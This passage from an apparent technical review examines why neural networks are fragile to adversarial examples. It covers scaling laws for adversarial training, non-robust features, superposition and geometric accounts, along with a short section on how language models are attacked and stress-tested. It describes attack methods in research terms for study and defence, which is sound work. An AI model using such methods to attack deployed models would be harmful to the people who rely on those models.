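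| Law of robustness, all 784 pixels | 47 million |
| Range over which robust accuracy rose | 200,000 to 3 million |

Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative and list four difficulties. Published estimates put the effective dimension of MNIST slightly above 10, but the law may require a larger number, because data packed into a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions. The noise level is also unknown, and they assume a couple of per cent. The law is about ℓ2 perturbations, but the experiments used ℓ∞ ones. Finally, the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images, which the law does not cover, so they assume that high robust accuracy implies both a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant.

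The shape of the curve fits the law poorly. Under the law, quadrupling the number of parameters halves the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, so robustness should improve gradually. The sudden jump from guessing to 90 per cent looks more like adversarial training failing below some network size and succeeding above it. The later rise from 90 to 95 per cent fits the law better, but it also fits almost any account in which size helps.

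### The prediction for ImageNet

For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, Bubeck and Sellke predict that good robust models need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Each image consists of about 200,000 numbers, but they assume an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude lower. With 2,000 dimensions, for example, nd (the number of images times the dimension) is 2.8 × 10¹⁰. The networks that had been trained robustly on ImageNet had between 10⁸ and 10⁹ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggest that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because the networks were too small.

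The prediction is very sensitive to its inputs. One cited estimate puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40, which lowers the requirement to 560 million parameters. Most adversarial training also uses ImageNet-1K, a subset with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. For this subset, with 40 dimensions, the law requires about 51 million parameters, which many existing networks exceed.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the largest published test in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They adversarially trained a vision transformer with one billion parameters on more than one billion captioned images from the web. Earlier adversarial training had used networks of up to about 200 million parameters. The images had no class labels, so the network learned to match each image to a numerical representation of its caption produced by a fixed text model.

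To reduce the computation this required, they did most of the training on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then trained briefly at full resolution with three-step attacks. In a trial with a smaller network, shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels on each side cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2 percentage points. Without the final stage, robust accuracy in the same trial fell from 52.5 to 39.3 per cent.

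The billion-parameter network classified 71.0 per cent of ImageNet-1K test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. This was 11.4 points above the previous record. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.9 per cent. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, a later paper on ImageNet, reports a robust accuracy of 71.54 per cent.

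A network with a tenth to a hundredth of the predicted parameters can therefore resist most attacks at this limit. This doesn't refute the prediction, because Bubeck and Sellke never defined how robust a good model has to be. It also doesn't show the effect of size alone, because Wang and colleagues used five times as many parameters as earlier work but about a thousand times as many images as ImageNet-1K contains. More training data should make the law harder to satisfy, but only for networks that fit the noise in the data, which a network with fewer parameters than training images is unlikely to do.

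### A scaling law for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues varied network size and training data separately. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on artificial CIFAR-10 images from generative models. The training sets ranged from 5 to 100 million images, and each network saw almost every image only once. Seven generator settings produced images of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is 0 if generated images have the same statistics as real ones. The ℓ∞ limit was 8/255.

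They fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula in the number of parameters N and the number of training images D. For a hypothetical generator of perfect images, it is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Worse images raise this last term. For their best generator, with an FID of 1.65, it is about 0.56, and the constant 9.89 becomes about 7.5. The loss also translates into robust accuracy, by a rule fitted to the same experiments:

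robust accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss

With images from the best generator, the two formulas together give the following predictions.

| Parameters | Training images | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 100 million | 67% |
| 300 million | 10 million | 65% |
| 300 million | 100 million | 71% |
| 300 million | 1 billion | 74% |
| 3 billion | 100 million | 73% |
| 3 billion | 1 billion | 76% |
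| Unlimited | Unlimited | 84% |

These figures are for a 40-step gradient attack, which gives accuracies about 1 point higher than AutoAttack does. Starting from the middle case of 300 million parameters and 100 million images, a tenfold increase in network size raises accuracy under attack by about 2 points, and a tenfold increase in data raises it by about 3. Larger networks are more robust, as the capacity explanation predicts, but the gains are gradual and no size eliminates the problem.

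Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, extra compute is best used by increasing N and D at about the same rate. Each training step also takes about nine times as much compute as in ordinary training, mainly because constructing each perturbation takes ten gradient steps.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice by comparing networks trained with the same amount of compute. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59 per cent, about 1 point higher than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. Size therefore did not limit the larger network, which would have needed more data to use its capacity. According to the fitted law, using a network half the best size for a given amount of compute raises the compute needed to reach the same loss by only about 10 per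 cent.

Their most robust network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, including repeats. Its robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent was still the highest on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, in April 2026. A modification called MeanSparse had raised the network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28 per cent, but a stronger attack reduced the modified network's accuracy to 73.10 per cent.

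| Benchmark | ℓ∞ limit | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2017 | 8/255 | Not given | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2024 | 8/255 | 366 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet-1K, 2024 | 4/255 | 1 billion | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The 2017 row shows the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, tested with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack. The same architecture reached 95.2 per cent clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by about 8 points. The 2024 network is much more robust and also more accurate on clean images. Nakkiran's account predicts both improvements for a richer class of models, but the extra training data could also explain them.

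CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. The highest robust accuracy for it on RobustBench is only 42.67 per cent. The network that achieved this has the same architecture as the earlier CIFAR-10 record holder and also trained on 50 million artificial images. A network of the same size can therefore be much less robust on a harder task with fewer real examples of each class.

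### The predicted ceiling and human accuracy

With perfect images and unlimited network size and data, the formula predicts a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. Each tenfold increase in computation removes only about a quarter of the loss above this minimum. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their best network used between 10²¹ and 10²² operations.

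The exact height of the ceiling depends on which formula is fitted. A formula that models overfitting on poor images more closely has a remaining loss of 0.52, which implies a ceiling of about 87 per cent. Another, a simple power law, has no remaining loss. For one of the better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the lower limit of 0.56 that the main formula gives for those images. The straight-line conversion from loss to accuracy is also an extrapolation, because no network in the experiments came close to 90 per cent.

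Bartoldson and colleagues tested the predicted ceiling by asking three members of their own team to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. The three were right on about 64 per cent of these images on average. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 per cent, very close to the ceiling. They did much better on the unattacked versions of the 2,629 images, so most of their errors came from the attack rather than from the low resolution of CIFAR-10.

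Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly show the labelled object. In 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. For example, a horse could look like a dog even though no pixel had changed by more than 8 of 255 steps. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people rises to 96.46 per cent.

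These results weaken the claim that human vision resists all small perturbations, but the comparison favours people because the attack targeted the network. The sample of three colleagues is also small. The close match between 90.46 per cent and the fitted ceiling may be partly a coincidence, since the first depends on which images fool a particular network and the second on the choice of formula.

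An ordinary-sized network was robust on nearly every test image when Yang and colleagues included those images in its training data, so the ceiling is not a limit on what a network can represent. A network can memorise that a certain dog-like picture is labelled "horse", but no amount of capacity would let it infer this from other pictures of dogs and horses. For such images, the errors come from the definition of adversarial loss, which keeps the original label even when the perturbation changes what people see. The remaining gap of about 17 points between the best network and the human average on the valid images still needs an explanation.

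### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks have another problem that size alone does not solve, which Rice, Wong and Kolter named robust overfitting in 2020. Robust accuracy on new images rises to a peak and then declines for the rest of training, even though robust accuracy on the training images continues to improve. Stopping at the peak avoids the decline. In ordinary training, by contrast, further passes over the data usually do little harm to accuracy on new images.

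The network has the same number of parameters at the peak and at the end of training, so it can still represent the more robust function it had at the peak. The decline therefore cannot come from a lack of capacity to be robust on new images. It shows that lowering the loss on attacked training images can lead away from the best classifier reached earlier in training.

Capacity may still matter indirectly. Under the law of robustness, a network that is too small to fit noisy labels smoothly has to become steeper as it fits them, and a large enough network might avoid this. Bubeck and Sellke therefore cite the success of early stopping as evidence for their law. But a shortage of training data would explain that success equally well, because a network trained on too few examples can learn to resist attacks on each training image separately without learning anything that protects new images.

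Experiments with artificial images favour the explanation that learning algorithms miss robust classifiers, at least on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues gave their networks fresh images throughout training, so the networks had little chance to memorise them, and robust accuracy kept improving with more data. Networks trained on poor images overfitted sooner, and more images of the same kind then helped less.

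*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* uses larger networks and more synthetic training data on ImageNet, but still reports oscillations in the loss that lead to adversarial overfitting. Reducing these oscillations required changes to the training strategy.

### Larger networks with ordinary training

Without adversarial training, extra size gives much less protection. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks trained this way resisted one-step attacks better, especially when ε was small. But one-step attacks are weak, so this may only mean that the attack fails more often. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) varied the width of a seven-layer network and tested it against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses numerical optimisation to search for a perturbation. Wider networks were no more robust to this attack, and the paper concludes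 that capacity alone does not bring real robustness.

Comparisons between architectures give similar results. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) examined networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. The smallest network's parameters took up 1.5 megabytes and the largest's took up 512.6, yet attacks harmed the two to a similar degree. But the networks also differed in design, and the smallest made heavy use of residual connections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

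More data has not eliminated adversarial examples under ordinary training. In 2019, Facebook released image classifiers first trained on about a billion images with noisy labels. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports that these classifiers performed much better on images with blur, noise and other common defects than networks trained only on ImageNet. They were also somewhat more resistant to attacks that use the network's gradients, but adversarial examples were still easy to find.

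*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) seems more favourable to larger networks. Across 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate of attacks by 13.4 per cent on average, compared with 3.2 per cent for a tenfold increase in data. But the six kinds of attack were random perturbations, two kinds of mask, altered objects, common image defects and changes of artistic style. None of them uses the network's gradients to find the worst small perturbation. The result is about robustness in a broader sense, which can improve while adversarial loss at a small ε stays close to 100 per cent.

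This contrast is hard to explain by capacity alone. If networks were fragile only because they were too small, enlarging them should help under either kind of training. The theory of implicit bias instead predicts that extra width does little under ordinary training, as Vardi and colleagues observed in two-layer networks. Capacity seems to help mainly when the training objective rewards robustness.

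### Language models

Attacks on language models usually change or add words instead of shifting every input value slightly, so the results are not directly comparable with those for images. They still show a similar contrast. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al.) found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to improve but used more computation. Attackers succeeded more often when they used more computation, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained.

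Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make a stronger claim about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. In their theoretical model, the prompt contains N examples of a linear rule with d unknown weights. An adversary may shift the distribution of these rules by a distance ρ. For a simplified transformer with linear attention, they give the bound

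worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ²/√N

plus a term of order 1/N. The capacity measure m is the dimension of each attention head, the unit that compares different parts of the prompt. For a fixed increase in error, the shift that a model can tolerate then grows in proportion to √m, so a head four times as large tolerates twice the shift.

The proof does not establish that capacity causes this. By one of its lemmas, the trained model performs ridge regression, a standard method for estimating a linear rule. The formula for its predictions does not contain m, so models of every size would make the same predictions and be equally robust. The factor √(d/m) comes from a separate scaling assumption about the attention heads. Even if that assumption holds, the result is only an upper bound on the error, so it could not show that small models are fragile.

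In simulations with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerated shift grew roughly as m^0.45, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The models labelled texts as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labelled examples, some of which had their labels reversed. The researchers recorded the largest share of reversed labels at which accuracy stayed above 70 per cent. With eight examples, this share was 0.44, 0.51 and 0.59 for Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With four examples, it was slightly lower for the model with 7 billion parameters (0.57) than for the one with 3 billion (0.60).

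Zhang and colleagues describe this as a qualitative test, because reversed labels do not match the adversary in their theorem. The tolerated shares above 0.5 also cast doubt on the test, because the examples favour the wrong rule when more than half of the labels in a two-class task are reversed. A model that still answers correctly must be relying on what it learned in training about safe and unsafe texts, so the test partly measures how far the model ignores the prompt. The tolerated share also depends strongly on ordinary accuracy, with a correlation of 0.90 across the 21 models. Models of any size that scored below 70 per cent with correct labels had almost no tolerance, which the 70 per cent threshold more or less guarantees.

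## Experiments that separate the explanations

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict would make a fragile classifier robust. The table adds a fourth explanation, that adversarial examples come from non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse.

| Account | Larger model | More data | Better algorithm | Same algorithm on edited data | Perturbations transfer between models |
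|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Helps | Little help at a fixed size | Little help at a fixed size | No help, since the network is still too simple | Yes, if small models use the same fragile clues |
| Computational hardness | No help | No help at any feasible scale | No help if the algorithm is efficient | Helps only if the edit exposes the hidden structure | Yes, through the shared fragile clue |
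| Implicit bias | Little help under ordinary training | Little help | Helps | Helps if the edit changes which solution training favours | Yes, because networks learn similar averages |
| Non-robust features | Little help under ordinary training | Little help, since the features also hold on new data | Helps only if it penalises fragile features | Helps if the edit removes the fragile features | Yes, if models learn the same features |

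All four explanations can account for why adversarial examples transfer between models, and more than one of them fits the results on larger networks. Changing the training data while keeping the network and the learning algorithm fixed is a more informative test.

### Useful features that an adversary can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, carried out this test. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, they distinguish two properties:

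useful: average of y · f(x) > 0  
robustly useful: average of [ minimum over allowed Δ of y · f(x + Δ) ] > 0

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues has features of both kinds. Its strong feature, which equals the label 95 per cent of the time, has a usefulness of 0.90, and an adversary with ε = 0.08 can lower this only to 0.82. The average of its 10,000 weak features has a higher usefulness, 0.97 after rescaling, but the same adversary can lower this to −0.97. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so the resulting classifier relies heavily on the fragile average.

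Ilyas and colleagues point out that the hard tasks of Bubeck and Nakkiran also contain a non-robust feature, the faint signal that reveals the label. The explanations can therefore be combined. A non-robust feature lets a network be accurate without being robust, and limited capacity, limited computation or the bias of training may explain why the network doesn't learn a robust classifier instead.

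Fragile features can also mislead a learner that has enough capacity, data and computation. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two normal distributions with opposite means, where the most accurate classifier is linear and weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. If one coordinate has a mean of ±1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.0025, the weights are 1 and 40. The classifier has an error rate of 1.3 per cent, but a perturbation of length 0.125 moves a typical input to the decision boundary.

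In a slightly simplified version of the problem, adversarial training learns the same means but replaces each variance v with

v/2 + s + √(s·v + v²/4)

where s grows with the adversary's limit. At s = 0.1, the two weights become nearly equal. The adversary now needs a perturbation of length 0.77, but the error rate rises to about 14 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues also give a two-dimensional example without this trade-off, in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training still learns a fragile one.

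### Ordinary training on edited images

To remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to bring its activations in the network's last hidden layer close to those of x. They then gave the adjusted image x's label. The features that the robust network uses therefore still predict the label, while anything left over from the random starting image does not.

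They then trained a new network on the edited images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinarily trained network to edit the images.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
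| Ordinary, edited with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, edited with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the robust accuracy of networks trained on the robust dataset by at most 2 percentage points. However, the ℓ2 limits are small compared with the ℓ2 distance of 1.7 that the usual ℓ∞ limit allows.

An ordinary network can therefore become partly robust through ordinary training once fragile features no longer predict the label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, conclude that no part of the standard method, such as stochastic gradient descent or the ResNet architecture, makes networks fragile on every dataset. This rules out the simplest version of the implicit-bias account, but it doesn't contradict the theorems about clusters, which concern particular kinds of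 data. Changing the data can change which solution gradient descent favours, as finer labels did in the cluster task.

The experiment adds less evidence about capacity. Adversarial training had already produced a more robust network of the same kind, so size does not explain why the ordinarily trained network was so fragile. Too little capacity could still cause the remaining errors.

A good objection to the whole experiment is that it needs an already robust network to produce the edited images, so adversarial training did the hard part, finding robust features, before ordinary training began. Ilyas and colleagues grant that their procedure is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They rule out the possibility that the images merely encode the first network's weights, because networks with other architectures also learned from them. But the images can still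 pass on the features that adversarial training found.

Even so, the result is some evidence against computational hardness. In the statistical query (SQ) task of Bubeck and colleagues, someone who knows the hidden directions could edit the data in a similar way, taking a random input and changing only its position along those directions. The coordinate that gave away the label would no longer predict it, and no efficient SQ algorithm could learn even an accurate classifier from such data. Ordinary training, however, learned a fairly accurate and partly robust classifier from the edited photographs.

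The editing may have made the robust features easier to find than they are in real photographs, which would weaken this inference. The inference also covers only the features that the first network found. That network had a robust accuracy of 70.9 per cent, and the experiment cannot show whether the robust features it missed are hard to learn.

### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features alone are enough for accuracy on ordinary images. They perturbed each training image so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 would assign it to a target class, then relabelled the image with that class. The perturbations had an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger images of Restricted ImageNet, and were so nearly invisible that the images look mislabelled to a person. The targets were random in one dataset and always the next class in the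 list in the other, where pictures of cats, for example, were labelled "deer". New networks trained on these datasets were surprisingly accurate on the original test images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

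In the last row, the CIFAR-10 network gave 43.7 per cent of test images their correct label and only 16.2 per cent the label of the next class. A network that recognised cats by their visible shape would have learned to call them deer and been wrong on nearly every test image. When Ilyas and colleagues built the dataset with an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change under small perturbations, the figures were 5.8 and 65.5 per cent. The perturbations made for the ordinary network must therefore contain information that helps to classify real photographs. If they had only exploited accidents of that network, such as overfitting, a new network could not have learned anything useful from them.

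*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first and independently reproduced the result. Goh found that robust features account for a small part of the accuracy when the targets are random. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with them, but shifting the feature by 0.1 towards each new label creates a small correlation that a network can use. If every label is swapped instead, the same shift only changes the correlation from −1 to −0.9, so using the feature would lead to wrong answers. Goh found no evidence that robust features contribute to the accuracy in the next-class dataset.

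Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as a dataset made up only of another network's errors. He suggested that the new network is distilled from the old one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is their own hypothesis in different words. If the old network's fragile features did not help classify new images, a network that copied them would do badly on those images.

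Implicit bias could produce the same result, as the earlier example with 16 clusters shows. Let S be the sum of the 16 centres, each multiplied by its label. To fool the averaging network, an adversary subtracts a · S from a centre of class +1, or adds it to a centre of class −1, with a slightly larger than 1/16. Now swap all the labels and add up the attacked centres, each multiplied by its new label. The total is

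(16a − 1) · S

which is a positive multiple of S whenever the attack succeeds. A linear classifier with these weights labels all the original centres correctly, although every label it learned from was wrong. The direction S is thus a useful, non-robust feature, but the data do not force a network to rely on it. A robust network exists for this task, and gradient descent favours S over it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also suggests that the learning method matters. It compares four ways of training networks and reports that non-robust features obtained by attacking supervised networks become largely useless in self-supervised learning, which does not use labels. Robust features, by contrast, remain as useful as natural ones. The paper also reports that training on robust features alone does not make models robust in general, so non-robust features cannot be the only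 cause of adversarial examples.

Ilyas and colleagues also used the next-class dataset to study transfer. They trained five architectures on it and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. The architectures with the highest accuracy were also, after ordinary training, fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50. This would be expected if transfer depends on learning similar features.

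### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, answered that some adversarial examples contain no useful features of the target class. The standard attack lowers the loss of one network on a wrong class, and the gradient may add real features of that class along the way. An attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane might make the image bluer, for instance, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, he used ten further networks and minimised

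loss of the attacked network on the wrong class + average loss of the ten others on the correct class

All the networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack limits were 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 2.5 in ℓ2. He tested the resulting examples on a network that was not used in the attack, then repeated the next-class experiment by training another network on them.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After retraining: correct class | After retraining: next class |
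|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack almost always fools the network it targets but rarely fools another. A network trained on the attack's examples learns to match the images' visible content to the shifted labels. Adversarial examples therefore do not require useful features. The perturbations may still contain some features because the second part of the loss favours changes that strengthen the evidence for the original class.

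Nakkiran also constructed a task that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white or all black, with pixel values of +1 or −1. He added random noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel and made 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can separate white from black under any perturbation of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 per pixel changed its answer on almost every test image. After a single pass over the data, the network was still robust.

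Nakkiran attributes this fragility to overfitting, because the network needs a large Lipschitz constant to fit the wrong labels. But memorised labels do little harm when new images lie far from the mislabelled ones, as they do here. Pixel noise puts two images of the same colour about 4.5 apart in ℓ2 distance, while a perturbation of 0.01 per pixel is only 0.55 long. A robust classifier could therefore use brightness everywhere except within a distance of 1 of each mislabelled training image.

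Storing the roughly 1,000 exceptions takes about 3 million numbers, and a ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters. The task therefore seems to be better evidence for a harmful implicit bias than for a lack of capacity, although the parameter count does not prove that a ResNet18 can compute this classifier.

In their response, Engstrom and colleagues say they meant to claim only that some, not all, adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the "bugs" in models will not be enough. They see Nakkiran's attack as further support for their account of transfer, because the examples that fail to transfer are also the ones a new network cannot learn from. When they added his dataset to their comparison of five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

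They also cite the figures of 43.7 and 16.2 per cent as evidence that networks trained on the next-class dataset rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. Nakkiran reproduced the experiment with standard ℓ∞ attacks and got the opposite result, with 23.7 per cent for the correct class and 40.4 per cent for the next. Which features the networks rely on more therefore depends on the attack or other details of the set-up.

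The two sides also disagree about the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran considers it vacuous because adding a useless but very sensitive term to any robust feature produces a non-robust one, so every distribution has them. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that mixtures cannot explain the next-class experiment. An attack would reverse only the useless term, so the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

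### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different capacity explanation. They treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store 100 features in slightly overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. This works because few features are active at once and the network can use a threshold to suppress the faint interference between them.

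If the 100 directions are spread evenly, two of them typically have an inner product of about 0.2. An adversary can raise one chosen feature by changing each of the 99 others by 0.05 in whichever direction raises it. Together, these changes raise the chosen feature by about 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or roughly 1, as much as if it were fully present. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and shift it by about 0.1. Superposition can therefore reproduce the contrast between random and adversarial perturbations.

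Here the network lacks room within a layer, rather than the ability to represent a complex function. A larger network has more room, but ordinary training may fill it with more features. That would fit the finding that larger networks are more robust mainly under adversarial training.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small models that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, from every input to one input in ten, since rarer features lead to denser packing. Across 30 models, the damage from a perturbation 10 per cent as long as the average input grew with the number of features stored per dimension, except for a dip where features form pairs pointing in opposite directions.

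Changing how often features appear also changes the test inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller, because fewer active features should leave fewer ways to attack the model.

They also ran the reverse experiment, training the small models adversarially. This made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension, even when features appeared just as often. In one pair of models they examined closely, the ordinarily trained model had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one. Many adversarially trained models were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

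For real networks, the evidence covers only the effect of robustness on superposition, not the reverse. Nobody knows how to change superposition in a ResNet18 directly, so Gorton and Lewis compared networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 perturbation limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

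This result has at least one other explanation, though the researchers could think of none. Adversarial training might make a network use both fewer features and fewer dimensions of each layer. Its activations would then be easier to reconstruct even if the features were packed just as tightly.

Attacking images with projected gradient descent also raised the average number of autoencoder features active in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351 per image. Interference would produce this increase, but an attack that works in some other way might too.

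*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, using networks from a single layer up to ResNet-18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training tended to reduce the number of features in networks with little capacity, but the effect shifted towards adding features as capacity grew. If large networks can become more robust while storing more features, reducing superposition is not the only way to make a network robust.

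### How much of image space a class occupies

The last account is geometric. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study what they call a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which is the set of all possible images that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and change the pixels by gradient ascent until the network is confident enough. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio

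(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

where each variance belongs to one principal direction of the samples. If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

For an ordinarily trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of one class it was about 10, and a second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. The gap was wider at higher resolution, where an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had equally high values for real descriptions and for a string of random letters.

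Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples arise because each class occupies nearly every dimension of image space, so every image should lie close to it. They confirmed two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The classes' dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the distance from random noise to a class grew as its dimension fell. In the most robust networks, samples from a few classes with the lowest dimensions looked like horses, dogs or deer.

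To show how dimension could affect distance, they model a class as an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then on average about

(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on the size of the ellipsoid

With D = 3,072, this falls from about 500 for small d to about 50 when d equals D. The distance itself falls from about 22 to 7. But 7 is about four times the ℓ2 size of the largest perturbation the usual attack limit allows, so high dimension alone does not bring a class close enough for the adversary to reach, even in this model.

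The measured dimension also looks more like a description of fragility than a cause of it. If a continuous network gives an image a probability above 0.9, a small enough change in any direction keeps it above 0.9, so the set of such images has all 3,072 dimensions whether or not the network is robust. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples are spread, which depends on how they were made. If a network is fragile, a tiny change turns almost any noise image into a confident "cat", so the samples remain nearly random noise, which varies about equally in every direction. If the network is robust, each noise image has to change a great deal, and the samples lose much of that random variation. Fragility by itself would therefore produce both a high measured dimension and a short distance.

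The comparison with natural images has a similar problem. A person still sees a cat after faint noise is added to a cat photograph in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of images that people would confidently call cats is far larger than the set of cat photographs. The larger set's participation ratio, measured from noise-based samples, could also be much higher than 10.

The link between dimension and robustness also has exceptions. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, but its ratio for the class "frog" was 3,016, almost as high as in the network with no robustness.

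Salvatore and colleagues suggest that new training methods could lower the dimension directly, but none of their 18 networks was trained to do so. Training a network this way, without showing it any adversarial examples, would be a better test of cause and effect. If the network became robust, that would be causal evidence for the geometric account. The account would still have to explain why ordinary training produces such widely spread classes. Possible explanations include too little capacity, computational hardness and implicit bias.
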